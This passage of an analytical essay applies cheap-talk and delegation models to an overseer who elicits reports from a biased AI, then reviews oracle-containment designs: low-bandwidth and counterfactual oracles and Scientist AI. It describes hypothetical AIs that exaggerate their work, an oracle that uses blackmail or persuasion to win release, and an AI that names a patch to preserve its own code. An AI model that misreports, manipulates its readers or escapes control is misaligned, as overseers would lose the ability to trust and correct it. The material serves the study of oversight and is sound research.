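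*t* + *b* = average of the states from *t* to 1 = (1 + *t*)/2.

This gives *t* = 1 − 2*b* and a ceiling of 1 − *b*. Below *t*, the overseer credits *b* too much and loses *b*² each time. Above *t*, her errors range evenly from *b* too high to *b* too low. The total loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3, which is 0.0015 for a bias of 0.04 and 0.054 for a bias of 0.3. The ceiling hardly matters at the smaller bias, where it is 0.96, but at the larger bias it is 0.7 and makes the loss a quarter lower than with free numbers. No fixed rule does better. Ball and Gao cite a result by Kováč and Mylovanov that rules that respond at random can't do better either, under conditions the shared example meets.

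Nearly all the reports under this ceiling are false, but the overseer can make them all true by rewording the rule. With a bias of 0.3, she could announce that she will credit 0.3 more than the AI reports, up to a report of 0.4, and will credit 0.7 if the AI reports "above 0.4". An AI that has done 0.2 of the work wants a credit of 0.5, so it now truthfully reports 0.2. The other reports become true as well, but every credit stays the same, so she acts no more accurately and her loss doesn't change. Alonso and Matouschek describe this reworded version of the rule.

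The AI gains from the ceiling too. When conflict is strong, its expected loss is 0.072 with the ceiling, compared with 0.173 when the overseer ignores the AI. But Melumad and Shibano found that, with enough disagreement, allowing communication can help the decision maker and harm the informed party.

### Why a ceiling beats coarse labels

When the form has two labels and the bias is 0.3, the labels lead to credits of 0.25 and 0.75, and the AI switches from the lower to the higher at a state of 0.2. If the AI can also claim any credit in between, it receives the state plus 0.3 at every state up to 0.45. This raises the overseer's loss by 0.0128 at states below 0.2, where the AI used to receive 0.25, but lowers it by 0.0240 at states from 0.2 to 0.45, where the AI used to receive 0.75. Overall, her loss falls from 0.0658 to 0.0547, and reducing the maximum credit from 0.75 to 0.70 lowers it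 further to 0.0540.

Rounding does not correct a bias that always points upwards. When the credit the AI wants falls between two available credits, the AI picks the nearer one, so the credit is rounded up about as often as down. The average excess remains *b*, and rounding adds to the overseer's error. The two-label form helped because its top label limited the highest claim to 0.75, and a ceiling gives the same benefit without the rounding.

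The argument depends on how likely the various states are. Filling a gap harms the overseer in the lower states and helps her in the higher ones, so the argument can fail if low states are much more common. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give the example of a truncated exponential distribution, in which the likelihood of a state falls steadily as the state rises, at a rate set by a scale parameter. If the bias is below that parameter, a ceiling is best, and if it is above, the overseer should ignore the report altogether. The second case may apply to an overseer whose agents usually do very little of the work. Alonso and Matouschek also find that, in general, a single unbroken range of permitted actions is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

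Gaps can also be useful when the AI has to work to learn the state. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into an investigation that may reveal the truth. An agent that learns nothing picks the action that looks best on average, which is 0.54 in the shared example with mild conflict. If the overseer removes the answers around 0.54, guessing becomes less attractive and the agent investigates harder. Ball and Gao find that such a gap, combined with a ceiling, is best when the bias is small enough. A form without a middle option might therefore suit an AI that would otherwise tick the middle without checking, even though it loses information from an AI that already knows the answer.

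Treating the scale as continuous often overstates the overseer's loss. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, show that when the number of states is finite, the agent never gets its ideal decision, and in the lower states it gets something between its own ideal and the overseer's. In the 40-file review, the possible shares are 0.025 apart. With a bias of 0.04, the overseer can credit each share only 0.0275 too high, because the AI would then get no closer to what it wants by reporting the next share up. Her loss over most of the scale falls from 0.0016 to 0.0008.

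### An overseer who can limit only her own actions

Committing to a reading is hard to enforce, since someone has to notice when the overseer reads a report differently than she promised. Removing some of her options is often easier. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, study an overseer who rules out some actions in advance but chooses freely among the rest after reading the report. Their example is a university that must either grant tenure or dismiss the candidate after a fixed period. It can't delay the decision or offer more pay without tenure, but it hasn't promised to follow the department's advice.

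With a bias of 0.3, their formula gives two permitted credits, 0.34 and 0.66. The AI asks for the lower credit when the state is below 0.2 and the higher credit otherwise. After the lower request, the overseer infers an average state of 0.1 and would like to credit 0.1, but the nearest credit she has left is 0.34. After the higher request, she infers an average of 0.6, and the nearest credit is 0.66. She therefore follows both requests willingly. Her loss is 0.058, compared with 0.0833 if she had kept all her options.

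With mild conflict, the best menu has twelve credits about 0.08 apart, and the loss is 0.0020, less than a sixth of the best cheap-talk loss. This spacing makes the overseer reliable. She knows that each request is about 0.04 too high on average, but the next credit down is 0.08 lower, so she would gain nothing by moving to it. A menu of thirteen would also be credible, but its loss would be slightly higher (0.0021), because keeping her reliable would require the outermost credits to be so far apart that the AI would rarely ask for the lowest.

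Kolotilin and colleagues split the overseer's loss into two parts. The loss of information is the uncertainty that remains after she reads the report, and the loss of control is the loss from not acting on what she has learned. In cheap talk she has no loss of control but a large loss of information. Under the ceiling with strong conflict, the loss of information is 0.018 and the loss of control is 0.036. She accepts the loss of control to reduce the loss of information, which would be the full 0.0833 under babbling.

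A limit on how often the overseer may take an action can also draw out information, but less dependably. Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021), in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, give the example of a professor who praises two students equally until the hiring committee says it can interview only one. In their model, the sender commits to a reporting rule and, for any given action, prefers the state to match it. A tighter quota never hurts the receiver when there are two states and two actions, but they construct a case with three states in which it does.

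### Reading only some of the answers

The models above measure how far the overseer's action is from the truth. Vora and Kulkarni (2020), in *Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, ask how many states she can recover exactly. In their model, the overseer first announces how she will decode every message, and the sender then replies with whatever suits it best. If several replies suit it equally well, she assumes it will choose the one that is worst for her. Her best strategy is to decode only some of the possible answers correctly and deliberately get the rest wrong, because the sender can also lie with any answer she is willing to accept.

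Suppose, in a small questionnaire adapted from their example, that a fault has severity 0, 1 or 2. The AI gains 1 if the overseer reads the severity as one level too high, gets 0 if she reads it correctly, and loses 1 from any other error. If the AI can give any of the three answers and the overseer takes them literally, it reports 1 when it sees 0, and 2 when it sees 1. It also reports 2 when it sees 2, since any other answer would lose it 1. The overseer therefore reads only one of the three states correctly.

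Without the answer 1, an AI that sees 0 must choose between the truth and an answer two levels too high. The higher answer would bring a loss of 1, so it tells the truth. An AI that sees 1 still reports 2, as does an AI that sees 2. The overseer now reads two of the three states correctly. She could get the same result while keeping all three answers by announcing that she will treat a 1 as a 2, or reject it.

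Removing 1 from the allowed answers makes the AI's reports more truthful but no more informative. With all three answers available, the AI reports 1 when the state is 0, and 2 when the state is 1 or 2. With only 0 and 2 available, it reports 0 when the state is 0, and still reports 2 when the state is 1 or 2. An overseer who understood the AI's incentives could tell 0 from the other two states in both cases, but could not tell 1 from 2 in either. The restriction helps only an overseer who takes the answers literally, or a script that acts on the reported value.

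Vora and Kulkarni call the choice of how many answers to accept the receiver's dilemma. Accepting too many gives the AI more ways to lie, while accepting too few means it tells the truth about fewer states than it could have. In the questionnaire, accepting only 0 would again leave her with one correct state.

To find the best set in general, they draw a graph with a point for each possible state. They join two points if, in at least one of the two states, the AI would be at least as happy for the overseer to read the other state. She can't recover both joined states exactly, because in one of them the AI could send the message meant for the other and lose nothing. If no two states in a set are joined, she can recover all of them by accepting only the answers for those states and treating any other answer as an error, which the AI wants to avoid above all else. The largest number of states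 she can recover is therefore the size of the largest set with no joined pair. In the questionnaire, 0 is joined to 1 and 1 to 2, so the largest such set is 0 and 2.

The same method applies to a form with many questions, where a state is a whole string of answers and the AI cares about its average payoff per question. The *information extraction capacity* is the long-run factor by which each added question multiplies the number of recoverable strings. Formally, it is the limit of the *n*-th root of that number for *n* questions. The Shannon capacity of a graph, a measure of error-free communication, is a special case and is hard to compute, so Vora and Kulkarni mostly give upper and lower bounds on the information extraction capacity.

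For the three-level questionnaire, the upper and lower bounds are both 2. With ten such questions, the overseer can recover 2¹⁰ strings exactly, or 1,024 out of 59,049. The number of recoverable strings grows exponentially with the number of questions, but their share of all strings falls from two thirds for one question to under 2% for ten. The overseer can't do better by reading the ten answers together. If she insisted on a fixed total, for example, the AI could still raise one answer and lower another, gaining 1 and losing 1.

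That changes if the AI loses more from errors than it gains from exaggeration. Suppose it still gains 1 when she reads one level too high but loses 2.5 from any other error. With a single question, the overseer can still recover only two states. But with ten questions, she can announce that she will accept only forms whose severities add up to 10. The AI then has to lower some answers to raise others, and its best exchange is to raise two faults from 0 to 1 and lower one from 2 to 0, which gains 2 and loses 2.5. It therefore reports truthfully whenever the true total is 10, and 8,953 strings meet that condition, almost nine times as many as before. The overseer can now distinguish thousands of cases that separate questions would have merged, because she restricts combinations of answers while leaving all three levels on the form.

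A follow-up, *Achievable Rates for Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender* (2023), allows the receiver a small chance of error and reaches a similar rule. She only needs to correctly decode strings in which each answer appears about as often as it usually does in reality. If she also tries to recover strings with a very different mix, the sender has more freedom to lie and her chance of error goes up.

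### What it costs to keep the commitment

All of these rules require the overseer to act, at least sometimes, against what she has inferred. Under the ceiling for strong conflict, an AI that has done 0.2 of the work asks for 0.5. She can infer the true share because she knows the AI's bias, but she must credit 0.5 anyway. If she credited 0.2 just once, she would avoid a loss of 0.09. But an AI that expected her to do so would ask for more, and the reports would become uninformative again.

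Alonso and Matouschek ask when an overseer who meets a new agent in every round would keep her word without being forced to. In their model, the true state becomes public after each round, and if she ever breaks her promise, all later agents treat her as they would in cheap talk. She can gain at most *b*² by breaking it, but she loses the ceiling's advantage over cheap talk in every future round. With a bias of 0.04, she keeps her word if she values each round at least 12% as much as the one before. With a bias of 0.3, the figure is 75%, because the gain from breaking her promise is far larger relative to what the arrangement is worth to her. Both figures depend on someone checking the work afterwards and on later agents learning how she behaved.

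If the overseer keeps a promise only when the temptation to break it is smaller than *b*², no agent will reveal an exact state to her. Alonso and Matouschek show that her best choice is then to offer a limited number of options, each leading to a fixed action. A short list of ratings is therefore the right choice when the AI has reason to distrust the overseer's promises, although it is a poor one when she can commit fully.

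Vora and Kulkarni's receiver has to keep a harsher promise, which is to refuse every answer of 1, even when the severity is 1 and she has a log that confirms it. If she makes an exception for reports that look honest, an AI that sees 0 can report 1 again whenever it expects to get the exception.

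## A channel that drops messages at random

An overseer who can't keep such promises can sometimes learn more by making the channel less reliable. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, showed that when the two sides' interests conflict, a channel that sometimes fails can carry more information than a perfect one. They trace the idea to the game theorist Roger Myerson, who imagined a player who can communicate only by a carrier pigeon that gets through half the time. The player releases the pigeon in only one of two possible states. If it arrives, the other player knows the state. If it doesn't, the other player can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. Both players do better with the pigeon than with reliable messages, which would convey nothing in this game.

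### A flag that arrives half the time

In the shared example, strong conflict (*b* = 0.3) rules out all communication through a perfect channel, and the overseer's loss is 0.0833. Suppose instead that the AI can raise a single flag or stay silent, and that each flag is lost with probability 1/2. The overseer sees only whether a flag has arrived.

Suppose the AI raises the flag whenever the state is above some cutoff *x*. If the flag arrives, the overseer credits the average of the states above *x*, which is (1 + *x*)/2. If nothing arrives, either the state is below *x*, which has probability *x*, or the state is above *x* and the flag got lost, which has probability (1 − *x*)/2. Weighting the average state in each case by its probability gives a credit of

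(1 + *x*²) / (2(1 + *x*)).

A lost flag earns the AI the same credit as silence, so the AI only has to compare the two credits. At the cutoff it must be indifferent, which means that the credit it wants, *x* + 0.3, lies halfway between them. This condition simplifies to

*x*² + 1.6*x* − 0.4 = 0,

so *x* is about 0.22. The overseer credits 0.61 if the flag arrives and 0.43 if it doesn't, and her loss is 0.0756.

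The noise works by making silence ambiguous. If every flag arrived and the cutoff were 0.22, silence would earn a credit of only 0.11. Any AI with a state above 0.06 would then prefer to raise the flag, silence would indicate an even lower state, and the cutoff would keep falling until every AI raised the flag. When half the flags get lost, nearly two thirds of silences come from AIs that did raise one. The overseer therefore reacts mildly to silence, so an AI that has done little work is willing to stay silent.

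Blume and colleagues separate this benefit from two drawbacks that it has to outweigh. If the overseer could always learn whether the state was above 0.22, her loss would be 0.0405. Losing half of the reports would raise it to 0.0619, even if she knew which ones were missing. Because she doesn't know, it rises further, to 0.0756.

Losing fewer flags reduces both drawbacks but also makes silence more damaging to the AI, so the cutoff falls. By Blume and colleagues' formula, when the bias is 0.3, it is best to lose 13.5% of flags. The cutoff is then 0.133, the credits are 0.57 and 0.30, and the overseer's loss is 0.07. They also prove that any level of noise is better than none when the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2. Even if nine in ten flags are lost, the overseer's loss is 0.082.

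With mild conflict, a perfect channel already supports four messages, and dropping messages at random helps much less. The best drop rate is 0.17%, or about one message in 576. The AI stays silent in the lowest range and sends a different message in each of the other three. The boundaries move from 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51 to 0.04, 0.20 and 0.52, which makes the ranges slightly more equal, and the overseer's loss falls from 0.0132 to 0.0128. If the channel drops more than about 0.65% of messages, this arrangement is worse for her than a perfect channel.

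### The most a mediator can achieve

A random channel is a crude kind of mediator. A more sophisticated one could hear the AI's full report in private and then recommend an action, which the overseer would be free to ignore. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, asked how much any such neutral mediator could achieve under the assumptions of the shared example. They found that the overseer's loss depends only on the bias and on how the AI fares in the lowest state:

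loss = (*b*(1 − *b*) + ℓ₀) / 3,

where ℓ₀ is the AI's expected loss when the state is 0. Two requirements lead to this result. The AI must have no reason to lie to the mediator, which determines how its payoff changes from one state to the next. And the overseer must be willing to follow every recommendation, so each one has to equal the average of the states in which she hears it.

Since ℓ₀ can't be negative, no mediator can bring the overseer's loss below *b*(1 − *b*)/3, which is 0.0128 for a bias of 0.04 and 0.07 for a bias of 0.3. The formula also explains the earlier results for strong conflict. Under babbling, an AI in state 0 receives 0.5 when it wants 0.3, so ℓ₀ is 0.04 and the overseer's loss is 0.0833. With the half-delivered flag, the AI receives 0.43, which lowers ℓ₀ to 0.017. At the best rate of message loss, it receives exactly what it wants, so ℓ₀ is 0.

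The best noisy channel therefore does as well as any mediator. A mediator that only passed on all or part of the AI's report would add nothing, because the AI could do the same. When the bias is below 1/2, an optimal mediator has to randomise, except at certain values, such as 1/8 and 1/32, where clear talk already does as well as any mediator could. Above 1/2, no mediator can improve on babbling.

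If the conflict is mild, the two parties can create the randomness themselves in a conversation. Goltsman and colleagues show that a two-round scheme by Krishna and Morgan reaches the mediator's limit whenever the bias is at most 1/8. With a bias of 0.04, the AI first reports whether the state is above or below 0.32. At the same time, both parties send random messages that together decide whether the conversation may continue, and neither party can change the odds alone. If the AI reports a state below 0.32, it then says whether the state is above 0.08. If it reports a state above 0.32, the conversation has a 21% chance of ending there, and otherwise the AI says whether the state is above 0.58. The risk of being unable to say more deters the AI from claiming that the state is above 0.32 when it is just below. No conversation with a fixed number of rounds reaches the limit when the bias is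 between 1/8 and 1/2.

An overseer who can bind herself to a capped scale does better than any mediator, with losses of 0.0015 and 0.054 in the two cases. The advantage of commitment can disappear when she has only two possible actions. For a broad class of such games, Whitmeyer (2020) proves in *Bayesian Elicitation* that an overseer who chooses how much noise to put between herself and the sender does as well as one who commits to a response to every message.

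In Whitmeyer's example, head office must decide whether to close a branch that has a two-thirds chance of being viable. The local manager always wants the branch to stay open, but prefers to invest in new equipment only if it is viable. If head office could see the investment, the manager of a failing branch would invest to keep it open, and head office would decide correctly only two thirds of the time. If a middle manager instead reports "fine" after every investment, and "fine" or "bad" with equal probability when there is none, the manager of a failing branch is willing not to invest, and head office decides correctly five times in six. This improvement depends on the manager caring about the investment itself. An AI that wanted only approval would always send whichever message was more likely to get it, even with noise.

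### An AI that may lack the words

Silence can also be ambiguous when the channel has no noise. In *Language Barriers*, Blume and Board (2009) let messages travel perfectly but assume that the sender may not have all of them available, and that only the sender knows which it has. Similarly, software could remove the flag from 13.5% of the forms it gives the AI and never tell the overseer which ones. An overseer who received an unflagged form wouldn't know whether the AI had chosen not to raise the flag or had been unable to. The cutoff, the credits and the loss of 0.07 would be the same as with the best noisy channel.

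Blume and Board also describe a single vocabulary that can reach the mediator's limit for every bias. Some messages are almost always available and others are often missing, and a sender that has a rare message also has all the more common ones. With strong conflict, the parties use a flag that is missing 13.5% of the time, and with mild conflict they use messages that are missing 0.17% of the time. The designer therefore doesn't need to know the bias, but the AI and the overseer do, because they must treat the same messages as meaningful.

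These results assume uniform states and squared losses, but Giovannoni and Xiong (2019), in *Communication under language barriers*, prove a more general result. Whatever the two sides' payoffs, there is some language barrier whose best equilibrium is at least as good as any equilibrium of noisy talk, and sometimes better. This also covers perfectly clear talk, which is noisy talk with zero noise. The result doesn't imply that every language barrier helps.

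A designer can also limit what the AI knows. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) gives the example of an art dealer whose piece is equally likely to be an original, a convincing fake or an obvious fake. The dealer would gain from selling a convincing fake but would lose its reputation over an obvious one. If the dealer can tell the two kinds of fake apart, it will pass off the convincing one as an original, so the buyer never buys. If it knows only whether a piece is fake, the risk to its reputation is too great, so it truthfully says which pieces are originals and both sides gain. A designer can't easily keep an AI that reviews files ignorant of its own work, but might be able to hide from it which gaps an auditor would notice.

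### Charging for some messages

Noise reduces the AI's loss from staying silent, while a fee increases its loss from sending the flag. In one of Hertel and Smith's examples, a fee can reduce the overseer's loss further than any mediator can. With a bias of 0.2 and two free messages, the boundary is at 0.10 and the overseer's loss is 0.0608. A fee of 0.01 on the higher message moves the boundary to 0.12 and lowers the loss to 0.0569. A fee of 0.02 moves the boundary to 0.14 and lowers the loss to 0.0532, just below the 0.0533 that is the lowest a mediator can achieve.

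The mediator's limit applies when the AI can communicate for free. If the AI pays a fee, the formula subtracts its average payment inside the brackets, so the overseer's loss can fall below that limit. With two messages, the boundary is at 1/2 − 2*b* + 2*c*, where *c* is the fee. For a bias of 0.3, the AI conveys information only if the fee exceeds 0.05, and the overseer does better than with any mediator only if it exceeds about 0.078. A fee of 0.1 reduces her loss to 0.0608.

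A fee can also increase the overseer's loss. In the example with a bias of 0.2 and a fee of 0.01, there is a second equilibrium in which the AI sends the message that carries the fee in the lowest states and the free message in the rest. The overseer's loss is then 0.0649, higher than with no fee.

### Whether the noise is worth adding

Even at its best, noise helps the overseer only slightly. With strong conflict, it reduces her typical error from 29 percentage points of the work to 26. With mild conflict, it reduces the error by about 0.2 points. At a bias of 1/8 or 1/32, noise can't help.

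The right amount of noise also depends heavily on the bias. The table gives the overseer's loss when the AI has a single flag.

| Flags lost | Honest AI (*b* = 0) | Mild conflict (*b* = 0.04) | Strong conflict (*b* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0208 | 0.0224 | 0.0833 |
| 13.5% | 0.0351 | 0.0361 | 0.0700 |
| 50% | 0.0608 | 0.0612 | 0.0756 |

If an overseer sets the noise for a strongly biased AI but the AI is only mildly biased, her loss increases by more than half. If she makes the opposite mistake, and the channel drops only 0.17% of flags when the bias is 0.3, her loss is 0.082 and she misses most of the possible gain.

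An honest AI does worse under noise partly because it has to adapt to it. When half the flags get lost, the overseer estimates the state at 0.43 if she hears nothing, so an honest AI stays silent in every state up to 0.62 instead of 0.5. A larger vocabulary removes this distortion, but reports still get lost. If an honest AI can send any number, each lost report leaves the overseer with only the average state as her estimate, and her expected loss is the rate of lost reports times 1/12. At a rate of 13.5%, this is 0.0112, nearly as much as the 0.0133 by which the same noise reduces her loss when the AI is strongly biased. Random gaps in vocabulary can also do more damage than their size suggests. *Language Barriers* (2013), the published version of Blume and Board's paper, finds that communication between parties with the same interests can suffer severely even when both know that their language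 skills are adequate.

The noise works only if neither party can undo it. An overseer who can read the AI's log can check whether it raised a flag that never arrived. If the AI expects her to look, she can again infer a low state from its silence, and communication fails when their interests conflict strongly. The AI must also be unable to repeat the flag without limit. Three attempts through a channel that loses half of all flags would leave a 12.5% chance that none arrives, which is close to the best loss rate for a bias of 0.3. Unlimited attempts would amount to a perfect channel, through which a strongly biased AI can convey nothing.

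## Question-answering AIs limited to a short list of answers

In all the models so far, a message affects the overseer only by changing what she believes about the state. With a very capable AI, she might also worry that it could use the text to persuade her to give it more access, or write code with a hidden flaw. AI safety researchers have proposed short lists of answers mainly to leave no room for such dangerous content, rather than to get true reports.

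The proposal grew out of work on oracles. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and finds even this limited AI hard to control. If its designers cut it off from every network and machine, it can still affect the world through its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists blackmail, bribery and feigned goodwill among the ways an oracle might get itself released. The paper also mentions informal experiments in which a person playing the oracle tried to persuade another person to let it out, and succeeded surprisingly often.

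Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible output would lead to its release, and release brings it the highest possible reward. An oracle that can output anything will therefore choose an output that leads to its release.

### How a low-bandwidth oracle works

A low-bandwidth oracle can't choose a dangerous answer because its designers write the list of answers before asking anything and exclude every one that might lead to release. To allow more general answers, they can instead estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that.

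The list also defines part of the question, and a scoring rule defines the rest. Suppose the list names eight companies and the designers want to know which company's shares will perform best over the next week. They read the answer at once and may act on it. At the end of the week, they rank the companies by share performance and give the oracle a reward of (8 − *r*)/7, where *r* is the rank of the company it named. The oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 5/7 for the third best and 0 for the worst.

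The oracle's score can also depend on human judgement. If funders ask the oracle which of eight research projects to support, they can't judge its answer by watching only the project it picks. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that the funders support both that project and another drawn at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

Each question has to be a separate episode, meaning that the oracle tries to maximize only the reward for its current answer. If it also tried to maximize later rewards, it could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but together lead to its release. Whether the oracle disregards later rewards depends on how its designers build and train it, not on the list of answers.

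### A biased choice among eight safe answers

An answer from a list of *k* carries at most log₂ *k* bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. An answer from a list of eight therefore carries at most three bits, while a message of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 has 10³⁰⁰ possible versions and can carry nearly 1,000 bits. If the overseer's response depends only on the answer, eight answers can lead to at most eight responses, and she can examine all of them before she asks the question. She must also ignore how long the AI takes to reply, because the delay can carry information too.

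Limiting an AI to a short list of answers restricts useful and harmful information alike, and it doesn't determine which answer the AI picks. Suppose engineers have eight possible patches for a fault and have checked that none of them can do serious damage. The best patch would save 70 hours of work, the next best 60, and so on down to 0, but nobody knows which is which. A patch chosen at random saves 35 hours on average. An oracle that maximizes only the reward in the ranking formula names the best patch, which saves 70 hours.

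Suppose that patch 6 keeps more of the AI's own code in place, and that this is worth 0.5 of reward to the AI. It then names patch 6 whenever (8 − *r*)/7 + 0.5 is more than 1, which happens when patch 6 ranks in the top four. In three cases out of eight, it names patch 6 when another patch is better, and the average saving falls to 62.5 hours. When the overseer hears "patch 6", there is only a 1 in 4 chance that it is the best patch. If the AI valued keeping its code at more than 1, it would always name patch 6, and the overseer would do no better than by choosing at random.

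Checking the patches in advance limited the damage, since the worst choice only wastes the 70 hours she could have saved. But it did not make the answer more likely to be true. In this design, only the reward encourages a true answer, and it works only if the AI has no stronger motive.

The reward can favour the wrong answer when the answer affects the outcome. Suppose company A's shares would rise 5% and company B's 4% if the oracle said nothing, and that being named adds three percentage points. If the oracle names B, B rises 7%, more than A, so the oracle earns the full reward for either answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. If being named added only half a point, for example, B would rise 4.5% when named, still less than A.

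### Getting long answers from a short list

Three bits are too few to express a proof, a program or a medical explanation. An oracle can still choose among long documents, such as eight detailed plans, but people have to write them first, which is much of the work. The oracle can't propose a plan that isn't on the list, and if every plan is bad, it has to choose one anyway unless the list includes "none of these".

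Whoever writes the list must also be able to recognise a dangerous answer, which is hardest when the AI knows far more than they do. With a length limit, they do not need to check each entry, but they may have little idea how short a dangerous message can be. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that a cautious designer may end up with far fewer answers than would be ideal.

Their remedy is to split a large question into small ones. Suppose designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check the first half on its own, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain when someone reads the whole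 message. Some of the 1,024 combinations may be dangerous even if all 32 first halves and all 32 second halves are harmless on their own.

The same problem arises with repeated questions, because *n* answers from a list of *k* carry up to *n* log₂ *k* bits. Ten answers from a list of eight can form more than a billion sequences, too many for anyone to examine. Splitting a task into several questions works for tasks such as finding a fault by repeatedly asking which half of the code contains it, since engineers can test each half before they go on, but not for a long-term strategy whose parts make sense only together. Where splitting works, the checks also catch false answers, which limiting the answers to a list can't do by itself.

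### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows answers of any length but removes the reward for influencing the reader. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated scorer then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In every other episode, the system shuts the oracle down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. The reward is

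*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a score that is highest on average when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. Minus the squared error is one such score.

Since the oracle gets no reward when someone reads its answer, it can't gain by manipulating the reader or by making its own forecast come true. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing which events can affect the reward and showing that the actual state of the world after people read the answer can't affect it.

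Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies made profits from 0 to 25. If people saw it, a company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones, because it had learned to predict what would happen if nobody read them. If the scorer had used the public outcomes instead, a forecast of 10.5 for the same company would have been exactly right, because publishing it would have raised the profit to 10.5.

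*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the answer to prove false, because they intend to act on it. A prediction of what would happen if nobody read it can therefore be what they need. The paper proposes a variant in which the answers go unread only in the model world that the AI uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real answers.

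Armstrong and O'Rourke's own version needs a real outcome to score the oracle's answer against. An oracle can usefully predict whether a treatment works only if doctors test the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden. The doctors also can't ask a second oracle the same question in those cases, because the first would then predict a world shaped by the second one's answer. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports on a competition for good questions to ask an oracle. The best suggestions had the oracle predict what people would have achieved if they had done a difficult piece of work themselves, with people doing that work only when the answer stays hidden.

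*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, an online post, translates the design into machine learning terms. This kind of training never rewards an effect on readers, but the AI could still have motives that come from elsewhere. Suppose the AI that values patch 6 at 0.5 gets this benefit only if people read its answer, and the system hides 1% of answers. By naming patch 6 when another is better, the AI would lose at most 0.01 of expected reward and gain 0.495. It would therefore always name patch 6, whereas the low-bandwidth oracle with the same motive did so only half the time.

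### Probabilities for stated claims

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, the main current descendant of these designs, as an alternative to AI agents. Scientist AI would explain observations and estimate how likely a claim is in a given context, without pursuing goals. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from an agent's proposed action. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to build an alternative to today's leading models.

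*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a system that can release only a probability written with a fixed number of binary digits, or a symbol meaning that it offers no prediction. With three digits, the eight possible outputs are the seven probabilities from 1/8 to 7/8 and the refusal. With sixteen digits there are 65,536, which is still very few compared with the number of possible prose answers. Such a number is too short to contain a threat or a flawed program, and software can compare it with a safety threshold. The system may also show the statements it used to reach the number, but these are in ordinary language, so anyone who reads them loses some of that protection.

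The format doesn't stop the system from giving a probability of 1/8 when the evidence supports 7/8. Bengio and colleagues rely on training to prevent this. They convert most sources into records of who claimed what, so that the system learns to explain a claim instead of repeating it. Their training objective has a single optimum, at which every answer equals the probability that Bayes's rule gives for the chosen starting assumptions and data. Nothing in training may depend on what happens after people read a prediction, so developers may not even choose between saved versions of the system by comparing how each version's predictions turned out in use.

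The last rule removes the same motive as the counterfactual oracle, but without hiding any answers. To handle self-fulfilling forecasts, Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 making predictions for a world that the AI doesn't affect. The 2026 design is instead meant to release a number that remains right once people know it. In the company example, that would be 10.5 instead of 6. Some questions have several such numbers. A forecast that a bank has a 5% chance of failing might keep customers calm, while a forecast of 90% might start a run, and both could be right. Separate software then picks one by explicit rules that people can audit, for example by preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

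An overseer can partly check such a system by asking the same thing in different ways. Suppose it gives a patch an 80% chance of working, but also answers that the fault has two equally likely causes, and that the patch works 90% of the time for one and 40% for the other. Those last answers imply 65%, so the answers can't all be right. *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that a predictor that fails this test gives answers that depend on how the asker breaks up the question. Passing doesn't prove honesty, because answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

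According to the central theorem, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. A predictor is dangerous if it raises the risk of a specified harm beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how badly they do on the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a group.

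Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because a single learned habit of underestimating one kind of risk could cause all the errors at once. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The design can guarantee that the output stays narrow, but the argument that the AI will report its numbers honestly still depends on assumptions about training that nobody has confirmed.

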